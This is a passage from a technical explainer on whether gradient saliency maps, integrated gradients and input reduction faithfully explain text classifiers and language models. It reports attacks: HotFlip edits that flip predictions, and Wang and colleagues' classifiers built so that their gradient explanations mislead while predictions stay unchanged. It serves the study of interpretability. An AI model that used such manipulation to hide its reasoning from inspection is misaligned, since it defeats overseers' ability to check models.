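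Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalize this result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be, measured by how well that set can fit random labels. If the model is known to be linear, its gradient and output at one point determine it completely. If the model may have tiny ripples, or may be any differentiable function, the gradient at one point is not informative. It becomes informative again if the model's slopes and curvature have low enough limits. The theorem doesn't settle whether a particular text classifier is smooth enough, which has to be determined empirically.

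Negation adds a further complication because it changes the effect of another word. Suppose a classifier computes f = n·s, where s is the sentiment of an adjective and n is normally 1 but becomes −1 after "not". If "good" has s = 2, the output for "not good" is −2. The derivative with respect to s is n, so the gradient norm of "good" is 1 with or without "not", even though "not" reverses the effect of "good" on the output.

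In the trained network that Arras and colleagues studied, the gradient map for the class "very negative" gave a fairly high score to "thrilling" in "it's neither as romantic nor as thrilling as it should be". The signed method they preferred, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes shares of the output score back through the network), marked "thrilling" as evidence against that class. It also counted "not" as evidence against "very negative" before "horrible" and as evidence for it before "good".

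### Integrated gradients

The main reply to these problems within the gradient family is to stop relying on the slope at a single point. Sundararajan and colleagues start from a baseline, an input that is supposed to carry no information, and move in a straight line to the actual input. They average the gradients along the way and multiply the average by the distance that each input has moved. For the token at position i, with embedding xᵢ and baseline embedding x′ᵢ, the score is

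IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual text. Each token gets one signed number.

For f = min(1, a + b) with a baseline of a = b = 0, both inputs equal α along the path and f equals min(1, 2α). Each gradient is 1 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second half, so the average is 0.5. Each input changes by 1, so each gets a score of 0.5.

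The two scores add up to 1, which is exactly the change in output from the baseline. This is completeness, which gradient times input has only for linear models:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

It holds because, at every point on the path, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all inputs, of each input's derivative times the rate at which that input changes. Adding up the output's rates of change along the path gives its total change. The function has to be reasonably well behaved along the path, but the result still holds if there is a kink at a single point, as in this example.

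The method also corrects the map of the toy recurrent network. With an all-zero baseline, "interesting" gets about 0.05, "hate" gets about −1.02, and the two neutral words get zero. Near the baseline, the state is close to zero, where tanh is steep, so the average includes the region where "hate" had its effect.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. Each step needs its own gradient, so the method takes that many times as much computation as a plain saliency map. If the scores don't add up to the change in output, as completeness requires, the user can increase the number of steps.

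Paths other than the straight line can also give complete scores. For example, if a moves from 0 to 1 first and b follows, a gets the whole score of 1 and b gets nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line by symmetry, since two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values should get equal scores. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims that symmetry makes the method unique. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give four new sets of conditions, each of which makes it unique within a class of methods.

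The scores also don't equal the effect of removing each input. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves discuss f = min(a, b) at a = 1 and b = 3, with a baseline of zero. Because a is the smaller input all along the path, it gets the whole score of 1 and b gets zero, even though setting b to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. A related method from game theory, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can change, gives each input a half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider preferring either answer "somewhat subjective".

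### What counts as an empty text

The scores depend on the baseline as much as on the text. In the negation example, "not good" has n = −1 and s = 2. With a baseline of n = 0 and s = 0, integrated gradients gives "not" and "good" −1 each. But n = 1 could equally represent the absence of "not". With a baseline of n = 1 and s = 0, "not" gets −2 and "good" gets zero. Both pairs of scores add up to −2, the change in output from their baseline, and the method provides no basis for choosing between them.

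For images, a black picture is an obvious candidate for a baseline and also a valid input, but text has no equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, though they concede that no real text corresponds to such an input. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) attributes maps without any recognisable pattern to the zero baseline and calls the choice of a better one an open problem. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists three alternatives: the average of all embeddings, the padding token (a filler that brings texts to equal length) and the mask token (which replaces hidden words when models such as BERT are trained).

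Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for using the mask token as the baseline. The padding embedding is untrained and could lie close to a meaningful word, whereas the model has been trained to accept a mask in place of any word. Switching from padding to masks greatly improved integrated gradients in Enguehard's tests. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared the two by the model's output at the baseline, which should be near zero. For 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with masks and 1.12 with padding. For a single token, however, it was 1.36 and 1.40, so even masks were far from neutral in very short texts. Language models that predict the next word generally have no trained mask. Madsen and colleagues point out that zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs to these models, which never learned to treat them as missing information.

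The points between the baseline and the text pose a similar problem because a vector halfway between a mask and "hate" is not a word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path through points near real words. Enguehard objects that changing all the words at once can produce intermediate sentences with a quite different meaning, and so moves one word at a time from the mask to its true embedding, keeping the others fixed.

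With that solution, completeness means that a word's score equals the change in output from the text with that word masked to the full text, apart from a final rescaling. Two runs of the classifier would give this removal effect without any gradients. The problem of redundancy also returns. In the example f = min(1, a + b), with zero as the mask, both inputs would again score zero.

### The impossibility theorem

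*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are both complete and linear give unreliable scores for some purposes, even though completeness seems to guarantee reliability. A method is linear in this sense if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

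The theorem concerns questions about what a model does when one feature changes within a small range around its present value, such as whether the output rises, falls or stays the same as the feature increases. The user must decide between two possible behaviours from the attribution scores alone. For any decision rule, the rates at which it correctly recognises each behaviour add up to at most 1 in the worst case over the possible models, which is no better than tossing a coin.

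The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature can take a continuous range of values that extends beyond the small range in question, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that small range. Second, for each of the two behaviours, the set of possible models includes models that behave that way inside the small range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can meet the second assumption when the behaviours themselves are piecewise linear.

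An example with one feature shows the idea of the proof. Let the feature be a = 1, the baseline 0 and the small range 0.9 to 1.1. Model A is f = a everywhere. Model B is f = 2 − a inside the small range, and below 0.9 it follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (0.9, 1.1). Both models output 1 at a = 1 and 0 at the baseline, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But if a rises slightly above 1, model A's output increases and model B's decreases.

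The construction works in general because a complete score depends on the model's output at the baseline, and one can change that output without changing the model's behaviour near the input. For example, setting model A's output at the baseline to 5 changes the score from 1 to −4 but leaves the slope at a = 1 unchanged. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which doesn't satisfy completeness. The gradient is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, so it distinguishes them, but its norm is 1 for both.

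Bilodeau and colleagues go further and state that the gradient always correctly indicates whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the changes are small enough. But how small they must be depends on the model. The formal statement fixes one range for a whole set of models, while the proof picks the range for a single model. For any fixed range, a function such as Ka² with a large enough K has a slope of zero at a = 0 and still changes a great deal within the range. They acknowledge that the gradient can fail for larger changes, and removing a word is usually a larger change.

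A worst-case theorem doesn't show how trained networks usually behave, so the paper also reports experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing on almost all of them. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. None of the datasets contained text. The experiments also tested the methods on questions about small changes to a feature, whereas people looking at a highlighted review more often want to know what would happen if a word were removed.

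Their practical advice still applies to text. They recommend running the model on changed inputs once the question about it is precise. In one of their examples with numerical features, detecting whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten features takes roughly 20,000 runs. Questions about words can take far fewer. Li and colleagues needed only one extra run of their simple network to find that it had not based its classification on the interesting plot.

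## Removing the lowest-scoring words until nonsense remains

If a saliency map is trustworthy, deleting the lowest-scoring words should not change the classifier's answer. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* by deleting those words one at a time. They could often delete all but one or two words before the answer changed, and people could make little sense of what was left.

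### Input reduction

Feng and colleagues define a word's importance as its removal effect, which is how much the probability of the model's original answer drops when the word is deleted. A positive score means the word supports the answer. Measuring these scores exactly takes one model run per word, so they estimate them all at once with gradient times input. They use the estimates in a procedure called input reduction.

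1. Run the model on the full text and record its answer.
2. Score every word that is still in the text.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score and run the model again.
4. If the answer is the same, return to step 2. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

Always deleting the lowest-scoring word may not produce the shortest possible text. Feng and colleagues therefore added beam search, which follows several shortened versions at once. At each step it tries deleting any of the five lowest-scoring words, or fewer once the text is short.

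Feng and colleagues used three tasks. In SNLI, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by picking out a span of words from a paragraph. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. The models were BiMPM, the DrQA reader and a network called Show, Ask, Attend and Answer, all of which read text with LSTMs. The researchers shortened only the hypothesis or the question and left the premise, paragraph or picture intact.

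The shortened texts averaged 1.50 words on SNLI, 2.27 on SQuAD and 2.30 on VQA. Asked the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Overall, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. Some increases are to be expected, because the procedure first deletes words with negative scores, those that seem to lower the model's confidence.

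To test whether people could make sense of the reduced texts, Feng and colleagues took 200 correctly answered examples per task. One group of online workers did the task with the original texts and another with the reduced ones. Workers also chose between each reduced text and a version of the same length made by deleting words at random.

| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
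|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1, a measure of word overlap) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% | 49.9% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% | 61.6% |

People barely preferred the reduced texts to the random ones, except on VQA. But some of the fragments made sense. For the premise "a man in a black shirt is playing a guitar", the hypothesis "the man is wearing a blue shirt" was reduced to "blue", the word that makes it a contradiction. For the premise "trucks racing", "there are vehicles" was reduced to "are", which is useless. The SNLI figures are also hard to interpret because workers may have had a default answer for fragments they didn't understand. If they tended to avoid "entailment", accuracy would fall on entailment and rise on the other two classes.

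### What this implies for the gradient norm

Input reduction could leave different fragments if it deleted words by gradient norm rather than by gradient times input. In the toy classifier that sums embeddings, gradient times input would reduce "the plot is dull" to "dull", the word that decided the label. The norm is the same for all four words, so it gives no order for deleting them. In other models, the norm may be higher for a word that opposes the predicted label than for one that supports it.

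The experiment therefore doesn't measure how faithful the norm is. Its result still matters for any explanation method, because the SQuAD model gives the same answer when the question is reduced to "did", regardless of how the other words were chosen for removal. A poor approximation doesn't explain the result either, since Feng and colleagues report that gradient times input selected the same words for deletion as removing each word in turn.

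### The "Broncos" question

One SQuAD paragraph describes where two American football teams prepared for the Super Bowl. The Panthers "used the San Jose State practice facility", while the Broncos "practiced at Stanford University". The question is about the Broncos, and the model correctly answers "Stanford University". It gives separate confidences for the answer's start and end.

| Question | Confidence (beginning, end) | Word deleted next |
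|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

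The lowest-scoring word in the full question is "Broncos", the only word that tells a person which team the question is about. Without it, both locations are possible answers, yet the model's confidence barely changes. Confidence falls only at the last step, when "Where" is removed.

Feng and colleagues attribute the problem here to the model rather than the scores. Deleting "Broncos" has almost no effect, so its low score is correct. Perhaps the model matched "Where did … practice" with "practiced at", a phrase that the paragraph uses only for the Broncos. Asking the same model where the Panthers practised would test this. If it again answered "Stanford University", the map would have correctly shown that the model ignores the team's name.

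### Overconfidence on fragments

Feng and colleagues propose two causes for the strange fragments. One is that neural networks are overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. The usual training loss never penalises a confident answer to "did practice Super?", because training includes no such text. Image classifiers can likewise confidently assign pure noise to a class.

Late in training, a network can reduce its loss by becoming more confident without becoming more accurate. To test whether this form of overfitting explained the overconfidence, Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on versions of the SQuAD model saved after every pass through the training data. The earlier versions gave similar results.

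Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits by one constant so that average confidence matches average accuracy. Feng and colleagues point out that this adjusts confidence overall, not on particular inputs. It also never changes which class has the highest logit, so every fragment that kept the original answer would still keep it after the correction.

Gradients and removal effects both measure changes in the model's output, so faults in that output affect them too. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) concludes that good interpretations need reliable estimates of uncertainty. It replaces the model's confidence with a measure of how well an input agrees with the most similar training examples.

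### Maps that change after a small edit

Feng and colleagues call the other proposed cause second-order sensitivity, meaning that a small edit hardly affects the answer but rearranges the map. Their example is the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After they delete "contest", "advertisement" is the most important word. After they also delete "QuickBooks", "advertisement" becomes the least important word and is deleted next. Researchers have searched for edits to images that disrupt the map, but nobody chose these deletions for that purpose.

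The scores in this illustration are leave-one-out scores (another name for removal effects), so the example isn't direct evidence that gradient maps are unstable.

Gradients can behave in the same way, however. How much a small edit changes the gradient depends on the second derivatives, which can be large where the first derivatives are close to zero. For example, at a = 3 and b = 0, the function f = a·b has a derivative of 0 with respect to a and 3 with respect to b. Moving a to 0 leaves the output at 0, but the gradient norm of b falls from 3 to 0.

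A saliency map can change as words are removed and still be correct for each input. In the earlier example of redundant evidence, f = min(1, a + b), removing b matters only once a is gone. A word with a low score in the full text may therefore become important after other words are removed, which is why input reduction recalculates the scores at every step.

### Training models to doubt fragments

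If overconfidence is the problem, one remedy is to teach the model to be uncertain about fragments. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on the whole training set, collected the shortest results and trained each model further to maximise

Σ log p(y | x) + λ Σ H(p(· | x̃))

The first sum covers ordinary texts x with their correct labels y, and the second covers the reduced texts x̃. H is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when all answers are equally probable. The constant λ sets the weight of the second sum (0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI, 0.0001 for VQA).

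On SQuAD, the mean length of reduced questions rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words, while accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed (from 77.4% to 78.0%). The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Mean length rose less on SNLI (from 1.50 to 2.20 words) and VQA (from 2.30 to 2.87), and accuracy on both changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Further training on randomly shortened texts of the same lengths did not produce this improvement.

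People also understood the new fragments better. Their F1 on SQuAD rose from 31.7 to 51.6, and their accuracy on VQA rose from 40.6% to 51.9%. But on SNLI entailment examples they reached only 32.4%, about chance, and on neutral examples they did slightly worse than before. The remedy also produces a different model, so the longer fragments don't reveal which words the original model used.

### Is the map strange, or the model?

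A strange-looking saliency map may accurately reflect a model that behaves strangely. The retraining experiment supports this reading of Feng and colleagues' results, because the same scoring rule produced more sensible fragments after retraining. Still, a fragment that is enough to produce an answer may not be what the model relied on in the full text. When two words carry the same evidence, input reduction would leave only one of them, but this would not show that the model ignores the other.

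On SQuAD, the model also still has the whole paragraph. The word "did" contains nothing about Colorado Springs, so the answer must come from the paragraph, perhaps because that phrase looks like a typical answer. A map of the question alone cannot show this. (Feng and colleagues report similar results on sentiment analysis and quiz questions, where there is no second text.)

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports a related result for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The model was correct 70% of the time when trained on only part of each SNLI example, and 91% when trained on full examples. Part of an example is often enough to predict the label, but a model that receives the full example can still use the rest.

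Fragments that look like nonsense can also contain real information about the label. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept only the 5% of pixels in each small photograph that mattered most to a classifier. People could not recognise the objects, but new classifiers trained on these pixels alone lost little accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, so the pixels were a shortcut that worked throughout the dataset. Carter and colleagues note that Feng and colleagues did not run this kind of test on text.

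Some indirect evidence suggests that SNLI contains shortcuts. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced hypotheses from BiMPM to a network with a different design, which made the same prediction for 81.3% of them. We would have little reason to expect so much agreement if the fragments only exploited quirks of one network. By comparison, a separately trained network of the same design as the original classified only 25.8% of Carter and colleagues' reduced photographs correctly.

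The method can also be at fault. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged BERT classifiers with a small network. They had trained this network to barely affect the predictions but to have very steep gradients at stop words such as "the" and "of". The merged classifier agreed with the original on 99% of sentiment texts and 98% of SNLI pairs. Yet the share of texts that input reduction shortened to stop words alone rose from 4.8% to 28.3% on sentiment and from 2.7% to 33.9% on SNLI. It stayed near zero on question answering.

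The merged classifiers must still have given the original answer to these stop-word fragments, or the procedure would have stopped earlier. Many different fragments may produce the same answer, and the gradients determine which of them input reduction finds. Wang and colleagues scored words by the absolute value of gradient times input, but their attack also affected the gradient norm. When they replaced the tokens that had the highest gradient norm, they needed more replacements to change the merged classifier's predictions than the original's.

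### Pretrained transformers

BERT and its relatives are transformers, attention-based networks trained on large amounts of text and then adapted to a task. Input reduction leaves somewhat more sensible fragments with these models than with the LSTM networks of 2018, at least by some measures. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, reducing the inputs to unmodified BERT rarely left only stop words, although an input reduced to just "dancing" or "flower" would also pass that test. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied input reduction with leave-one-out scores to BERT models that judge the sentiment towards a named aspect of a product or service. Most of the reduced examples it discusses had a meaningful interpretation, but the procedure never deleted the words naming the aspect.

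Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, deleted the lower-scoring half of the words at once, again scoring them by gradient times input. RoBERTa kept between 69% and 83% of its predictions across five datasets, whereas guessing would have preserved a third or a half, depending on the number of classes. One film review became "a–n won do to franchise", which RoBERTa still classified as negative with a probability of 99.96%. People judged 86% of the texts shortened in this way to be meaningless.

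Larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa were no better at handling such texts and the other distortions that Gupta and colleagues tried. Three standard methods of correcting confidence barely helped. Entropy training worked, as it had for Feng and colleagues, but sometimes lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. A better compromise was to add an "invalid" class and train the model to assign distorted texts to it. This model recognised at least 95% of them.

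Some researchers now use input reduction to look for shortcuts. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (2023) repeatedly masks tokens of a RoBERTa input according to their integrated gradients until the prediction changes, then collects the last fragments that preserved the original prediction. These fragments still need to be checked on other texts to see whether they are shortcuts.

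### Models of 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can't compute gradients for the leading closed models, and the closest recent tests shorten or degrade the input without using gradients. Several suggest that overconfidence persists. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) asked GPT-4o mini SQuAD questions ten times each while shortening the paragraph. On 148 questions that depended on the paragraph, accuracy fell to 5%, yet the most common answer still made up 52% of the responses on average. Some of the confident answers were reasonable guesses, such as taking "AFC" to mean the Asian Football Confederation when the paragraph about American football was missing.

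*When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from medical multiple-choice questions. Most models then chose a wrong option, often with high confidence, even though they could have answered that the information was insufficient.

Deleting words without regard to their effect does more damage. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, removed whole parts of speech from questions, beginning with small words such as articles and prepositions. Accuracy generally fell across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to single digits in the worst cases. Feng and colleagues searched specifically for deletions that left the answer unchanged, so the two results are compatible.

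In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened the worked examples in a prompt for six open-weight models by trying deletions and keeping those that preserved the output. On average, they removed 65% of the characters. Labels and logical expressions survived more often than ordinary prose, so the remainder was not random. But they tested only one prompt, and they shortened its examples rather than the questions the models had to answer.

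*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest recent counterpart to the "Broncos" case. It tested five frontier models on computer-generated yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Deleting the background and the description of which variables affect which, both essential for a formal solution, lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even without probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models did 11 to 21 points better than guessing.

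Clarke and colleagues also deleted single tokens and ran each altered question 100 times. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about 0%. They suspect that the models learned superficial patterns from published questions of this type. A simple classifier trained on such patterns reached 87% accuracy. If they are right, a faithful saliency map for GPT-5.2 on that question would have to highlight "hard", even if that looked odd.

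## Movie reviews in which neutral words get the highest scores

A gradient-norm map can also give its highest scores to words that seem irrelevant to the classification. In *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, Melamed and Caruana (2023) show this with a scathing review of a Steven Seagal film. The reviewer complains of "a poor story line" and "an impossible plot", but the ten words with the largest gradient norms are neutral, even in context.

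The classifier is an LSTM whose design and settings Melamed and Caruana took from a public notebook on Kaggle, a website for sharing data and code. They trained it for 50 passes through a set of IMDB movie reviews. The network reads exactly 500 words per review, so it cuts longer reviews and pads shorter ones. Each embedding has 64 numbers, which makes 32,000 numbers per review.

In a histogram of the review's gradient norms (normalised with the L∞ norm), many words scored below 0.1, most fell in a middle range, and a few scored much higher. Melamed and Caruana suspect those few scores are high because of directions in the input space unrelated to real text.

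### Directions without words

A classifier with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens receives only 30,000 different embeddings, which are isolated points in an almost entirely empty space. The gradient norm measures the slope in the steepest direction from a word's embedding, but that direction may not lead to any other word.

This is expected in high dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.125 for 64 dimensions. If a gradient pointed in a random direction, replacing the word would typically change the output by only an eighth of what the norm allows for a move of that length. This alone wouldn't affect the ranking, since dividing every score by eight leaves the order unchanged. The ranking goes wrong when the gradients of some tokens point towards possible replacement words much more than those of others.

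Suppose a classifier reads texts of two words, and each embedding has two numbers, s and c. The number s stands for sentiment and is 0 for "film", −1 for "dull" and 1 for "superb". The number c is 1 for every word. The classifier computes

f = 0.1s₁ + 3s₂ + 10(c₁ − 1)

where the subscripts give the word's position. In every possible text c₁ is 1, so the last term is always zero. The output for "film dull" is −3.

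| Token | Gradient | Gradient norm | Largest change from replacing the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | (0.1, 10) | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| dull | (3, 0) | 3 | 6 |

The map highlights "film", although replacing it with any other word changes the output by at most 0.1. Nearly all of the gradient for "film" lies along c, a direction in which no two words differ. If the weight of 0.1 were zero, "film" would still score 10, but replacing it would not change the output at all.

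In a real vocabulary, words probably differ at least slightly in every direction, but the problem remains if the differences are small. If c varied by only 0.001 between words, the last term could change the output by at most 0.01.

### Slopes that training leaves alone

Training would not fix this toy classifier. It changes each weight in proportion to the weight's effect on the loss, and the weight of 10 has no effect because it multiplies zero in every training text. That weight would keep its starting value, which is normally random.

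*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023), an earlier paper that Melamed co-wrote, analyses this effect in two-layer networks. It assumes that the data lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the input space, like points on a sheet of paper in a room. Training adapts the network's slopes within the subspace, but the slopes perpendicular to it stay close to their random starting values and can be large. Starting with smaller weights reduces these perpendicular slopes, as does L2 regularisation, which pulls all weights towards zero during training.

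Melamed and Caruana apply this theory to reviews. They assume that two typical inputs are about √d apart, where d is the number of values in each input. An average slope of about 1/√d is then enough to move the output from one class to the other. For d = 32,000, that slope is about 0.006, ignoring constant factors, whereas the theory predicts perpendicular slopes of around 1. They therefore treat an unusually large gradient norm as a warning sign.

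Their alternative score first discards every word whose norm exceeds a threshold, here 0.1. It then ranks the remaining words by how closely their gradients agree in direction with those of retrained copies of the classifier, because gradients left over from different random initializations should not agree. The new top ten words came from phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". Melamed and Caruana report a similar improvement for a classifier that detects malicious computer scripts.

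The evidence for this is thin. It consists of one review and one script, and the maps are judged by whether the highlighted words make sense, which measures plausibility. There is no reported test of whether either set of words affected the output. The theory also doesn't cover LSTMs, and the earlier paper leaves deeper networks and curved data sets as open problems.

Melamed and Caruana argue that reviews occupy a small part of the input space. They calculated that 6,000 directions account for nearly all the variation between reviews, leaving 26,000 unused. But some of those unused directions come from padding, which is the same in every short review, and Melamed and Caruana expect fewer unused directions in the text alone.

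LIME and SHAP also picked mostly neutral words from the review, including some with large gradient norms. LIME even marked "gets" and "getting" as evidence for opposite classes. Melamed and Caruana suggest that these methods have the same bias as the gradient norm. However, both methods remove whole words, which doesn't move an embedding gradually into the empty space between words. The overlap could equally mean that the LSTM relied on neutral words. In that case the original map was right, and the more sensible-looking one hides a fault in the classifier. Deleting the ten neutral words and running it again would have helped decide between the two explanations.

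### Estimating the effect of a real substitution

Unlike its norm, the full gradient vector gives a first-order estimate for a particular replacement. If a token's embedding changes from x_old to x_new, the estimate is

Δf ≈ (∂f/∂x) · (x_new − x_old)

In the toy classifier, replacing "dull" with "superb" gives (3, 0) · (2, 0) = 6, and replacing "film" with "superb" gives (0.1, 10) · (1, 0) = 0.1. The steep slope of 10 for "film" adds nothing to the product because no replacement moves in that direction.

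*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to search for small edits that make a classifier fail. One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every replacement at every position. Finding the exact effects would take a separate forward pass for each replacement, or about 6 million passes for a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000.

They also tried replacing words in film reviews. To preserve the meaning, they did not replace common function words, and they required each new word to be the same part of speech as the old one and to have an embedding with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the old word's. One or two replacements changed the classifier's label for only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. In one of these, a sneer at the title of the film *Enigma*, they replaced "good" with "terrific".

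A classifier that read individual characters was much easier to fool. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that it computes a vector for any string of letters, including misspellings, so its inputs fill the space more densely. This fits the geometric argument, because a steep direction is then more likely to lead to a possible input. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of density, because the strict rules for word replacements also made word-level attacks harder.

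The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the two embeddings. If the slope along the line between them changes by at most M per unit of distance, the error for a replacement at distance d is at most Md²/2, so doubling the distance can quadruple the error. Even the embeddings of similar words are not very close together. Two embeddings of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 0.63 times that length apart.

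Saturation can make the estimate useless. For the input "hate it though interesting" in the toy recurrent network, the estimated effect of setting "hate" to zero is 0.00004, while the true effect is about 1.7. The combined effect of several replacements also need not equal the sum of their estimates, because each replacement can change the gradients of the other words. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore recalculated the gradient after each edit when they searched for combinations of edits.

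### Paths that stay near real words

The straight path used by integrated gradients lies almost entirely in the empty space between word embeddings. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* measures the average distance from points on the path to the nearest word. To reduce this distance, its method starts at the input word and repeatedly picks a word close to the last one. It then adjusts each chosen word's embedding so that each number moves only towards the baseline, and uses the adjusted vector as the next point on the path.

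For BERT on one set of film reviews, this reduced the average distance from 0.302 to as little as 0.173. In tests that mask or keep the highest-scoring words, the new scores also did better than ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

Closeness to real words may not be the reason, since its correlation with the results of one of these tests averaged only 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00. Each correlation also uses just three points, one for ordinary integrated gradients and one for each of two versions of the new method.

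Enguehard later repeated the comparison with the mask token as the baseline instead of padding. Ordinary integrated gradients, which uses a straight path, beat the discretized version in 26 of 27 comparisons. Enguehard took this as evidence that the discreteness of words is not an important factor.

In the toy classifier, the baseline can matter more than the path. Along a straight path from an all-zero baseline, c₁ rises from 0 to 1, and "film" gets an integrated-gradients score of 10. If the baseline is a real word, the path is still straight, but c₁ stays at 1 and the absolute value of the score is at most 0.1.

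*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* identified another weakness of paths that jump from word to word, which is that their scores are far from complete. For BERT, the median error in the scores' total was 44% on one set of film reviews and 110% on another. Choosing words near evenly spaced points on the straight line reduced these errors to 26% and 15%.

The new method also did better than ordinary integrated gradients in most tests, but this doesn't show that its path was responsible. The new method used masks as the baseline, while some of the figures for ordinary integrated gradients are identical to those published earlier for a padding baseline.

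### Two classifiers that agree on every text

Even a classifier's outputs for every possible text would determine the underlying function only at the points that correspond to words, and the function could take any values between them.

Suppose each embedding is now a single number: −1 for "dull", 0 for "film" and 1 for "superb". Two classifiers read texts of two words and compute

f = a₁ + a₂

g = 5a₁³ − 4a₁ + a₂³

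where a₁ and a₂ are the two embeddings. The numbers −1, 0 and 1 are equal to their own cubes, so f and g give the same output for all nine possible texts. But the slopes of f are always 1, while those of g are 15a₁² − 4 for the first word and 3a₂² for the second.

| Text | Output of f and g | Gradient norms, f | Gradient norms, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| film dull | −1 | 1, 1 | 4, 3 |
| dull film | −1 | 1, 1 | 11, 0 |
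| superb dull | 0 | 1, 1 | 11, 3 |

For "film dull", the saliency map of g gives the neutral word, "film", the higher score. First-order estimates of the effect of replacing a word also fail, since replacing "film" with "superb" raises the output of g by 1, but the estimate is −4. Running both classifiers on the altered text gives the correct change in output for each.

The same construction works for any finite set of texts. One can add to the classifier a smooth function that is zero at the point representing each text and has any chosen slopes there. This can change the gradient at every text without changing the classifier's output on any of them.

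Researchers often require explanation methods to satisfy implementation invariance, which means that a method gives identical scores for any two models that produce the same output for every input. Gradients satisfy this requirement if the inputs include every possible vector, but not if the inputs are only texts, because f and g then produce the same outputs but have different gradients.

The term 10(c₁ − 1) in the earlier toy classifier is part of its internal workings but contributes nothing to any classification. This weakens one possible defence, that an explanation should describe how a network works inside, so networks with different internals may deserve different maps.

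A better defence is that the gradients of trained networks may not vary as freely as those of g. If a smooth function gives the right outputs for many words with similar embeddings, it is less likely to have an odd gradient at any of them. But smoothness is not guaranteed, as Wang and colleagues showed with classifiers that had misleading gradients.

### Adding one function to every logit

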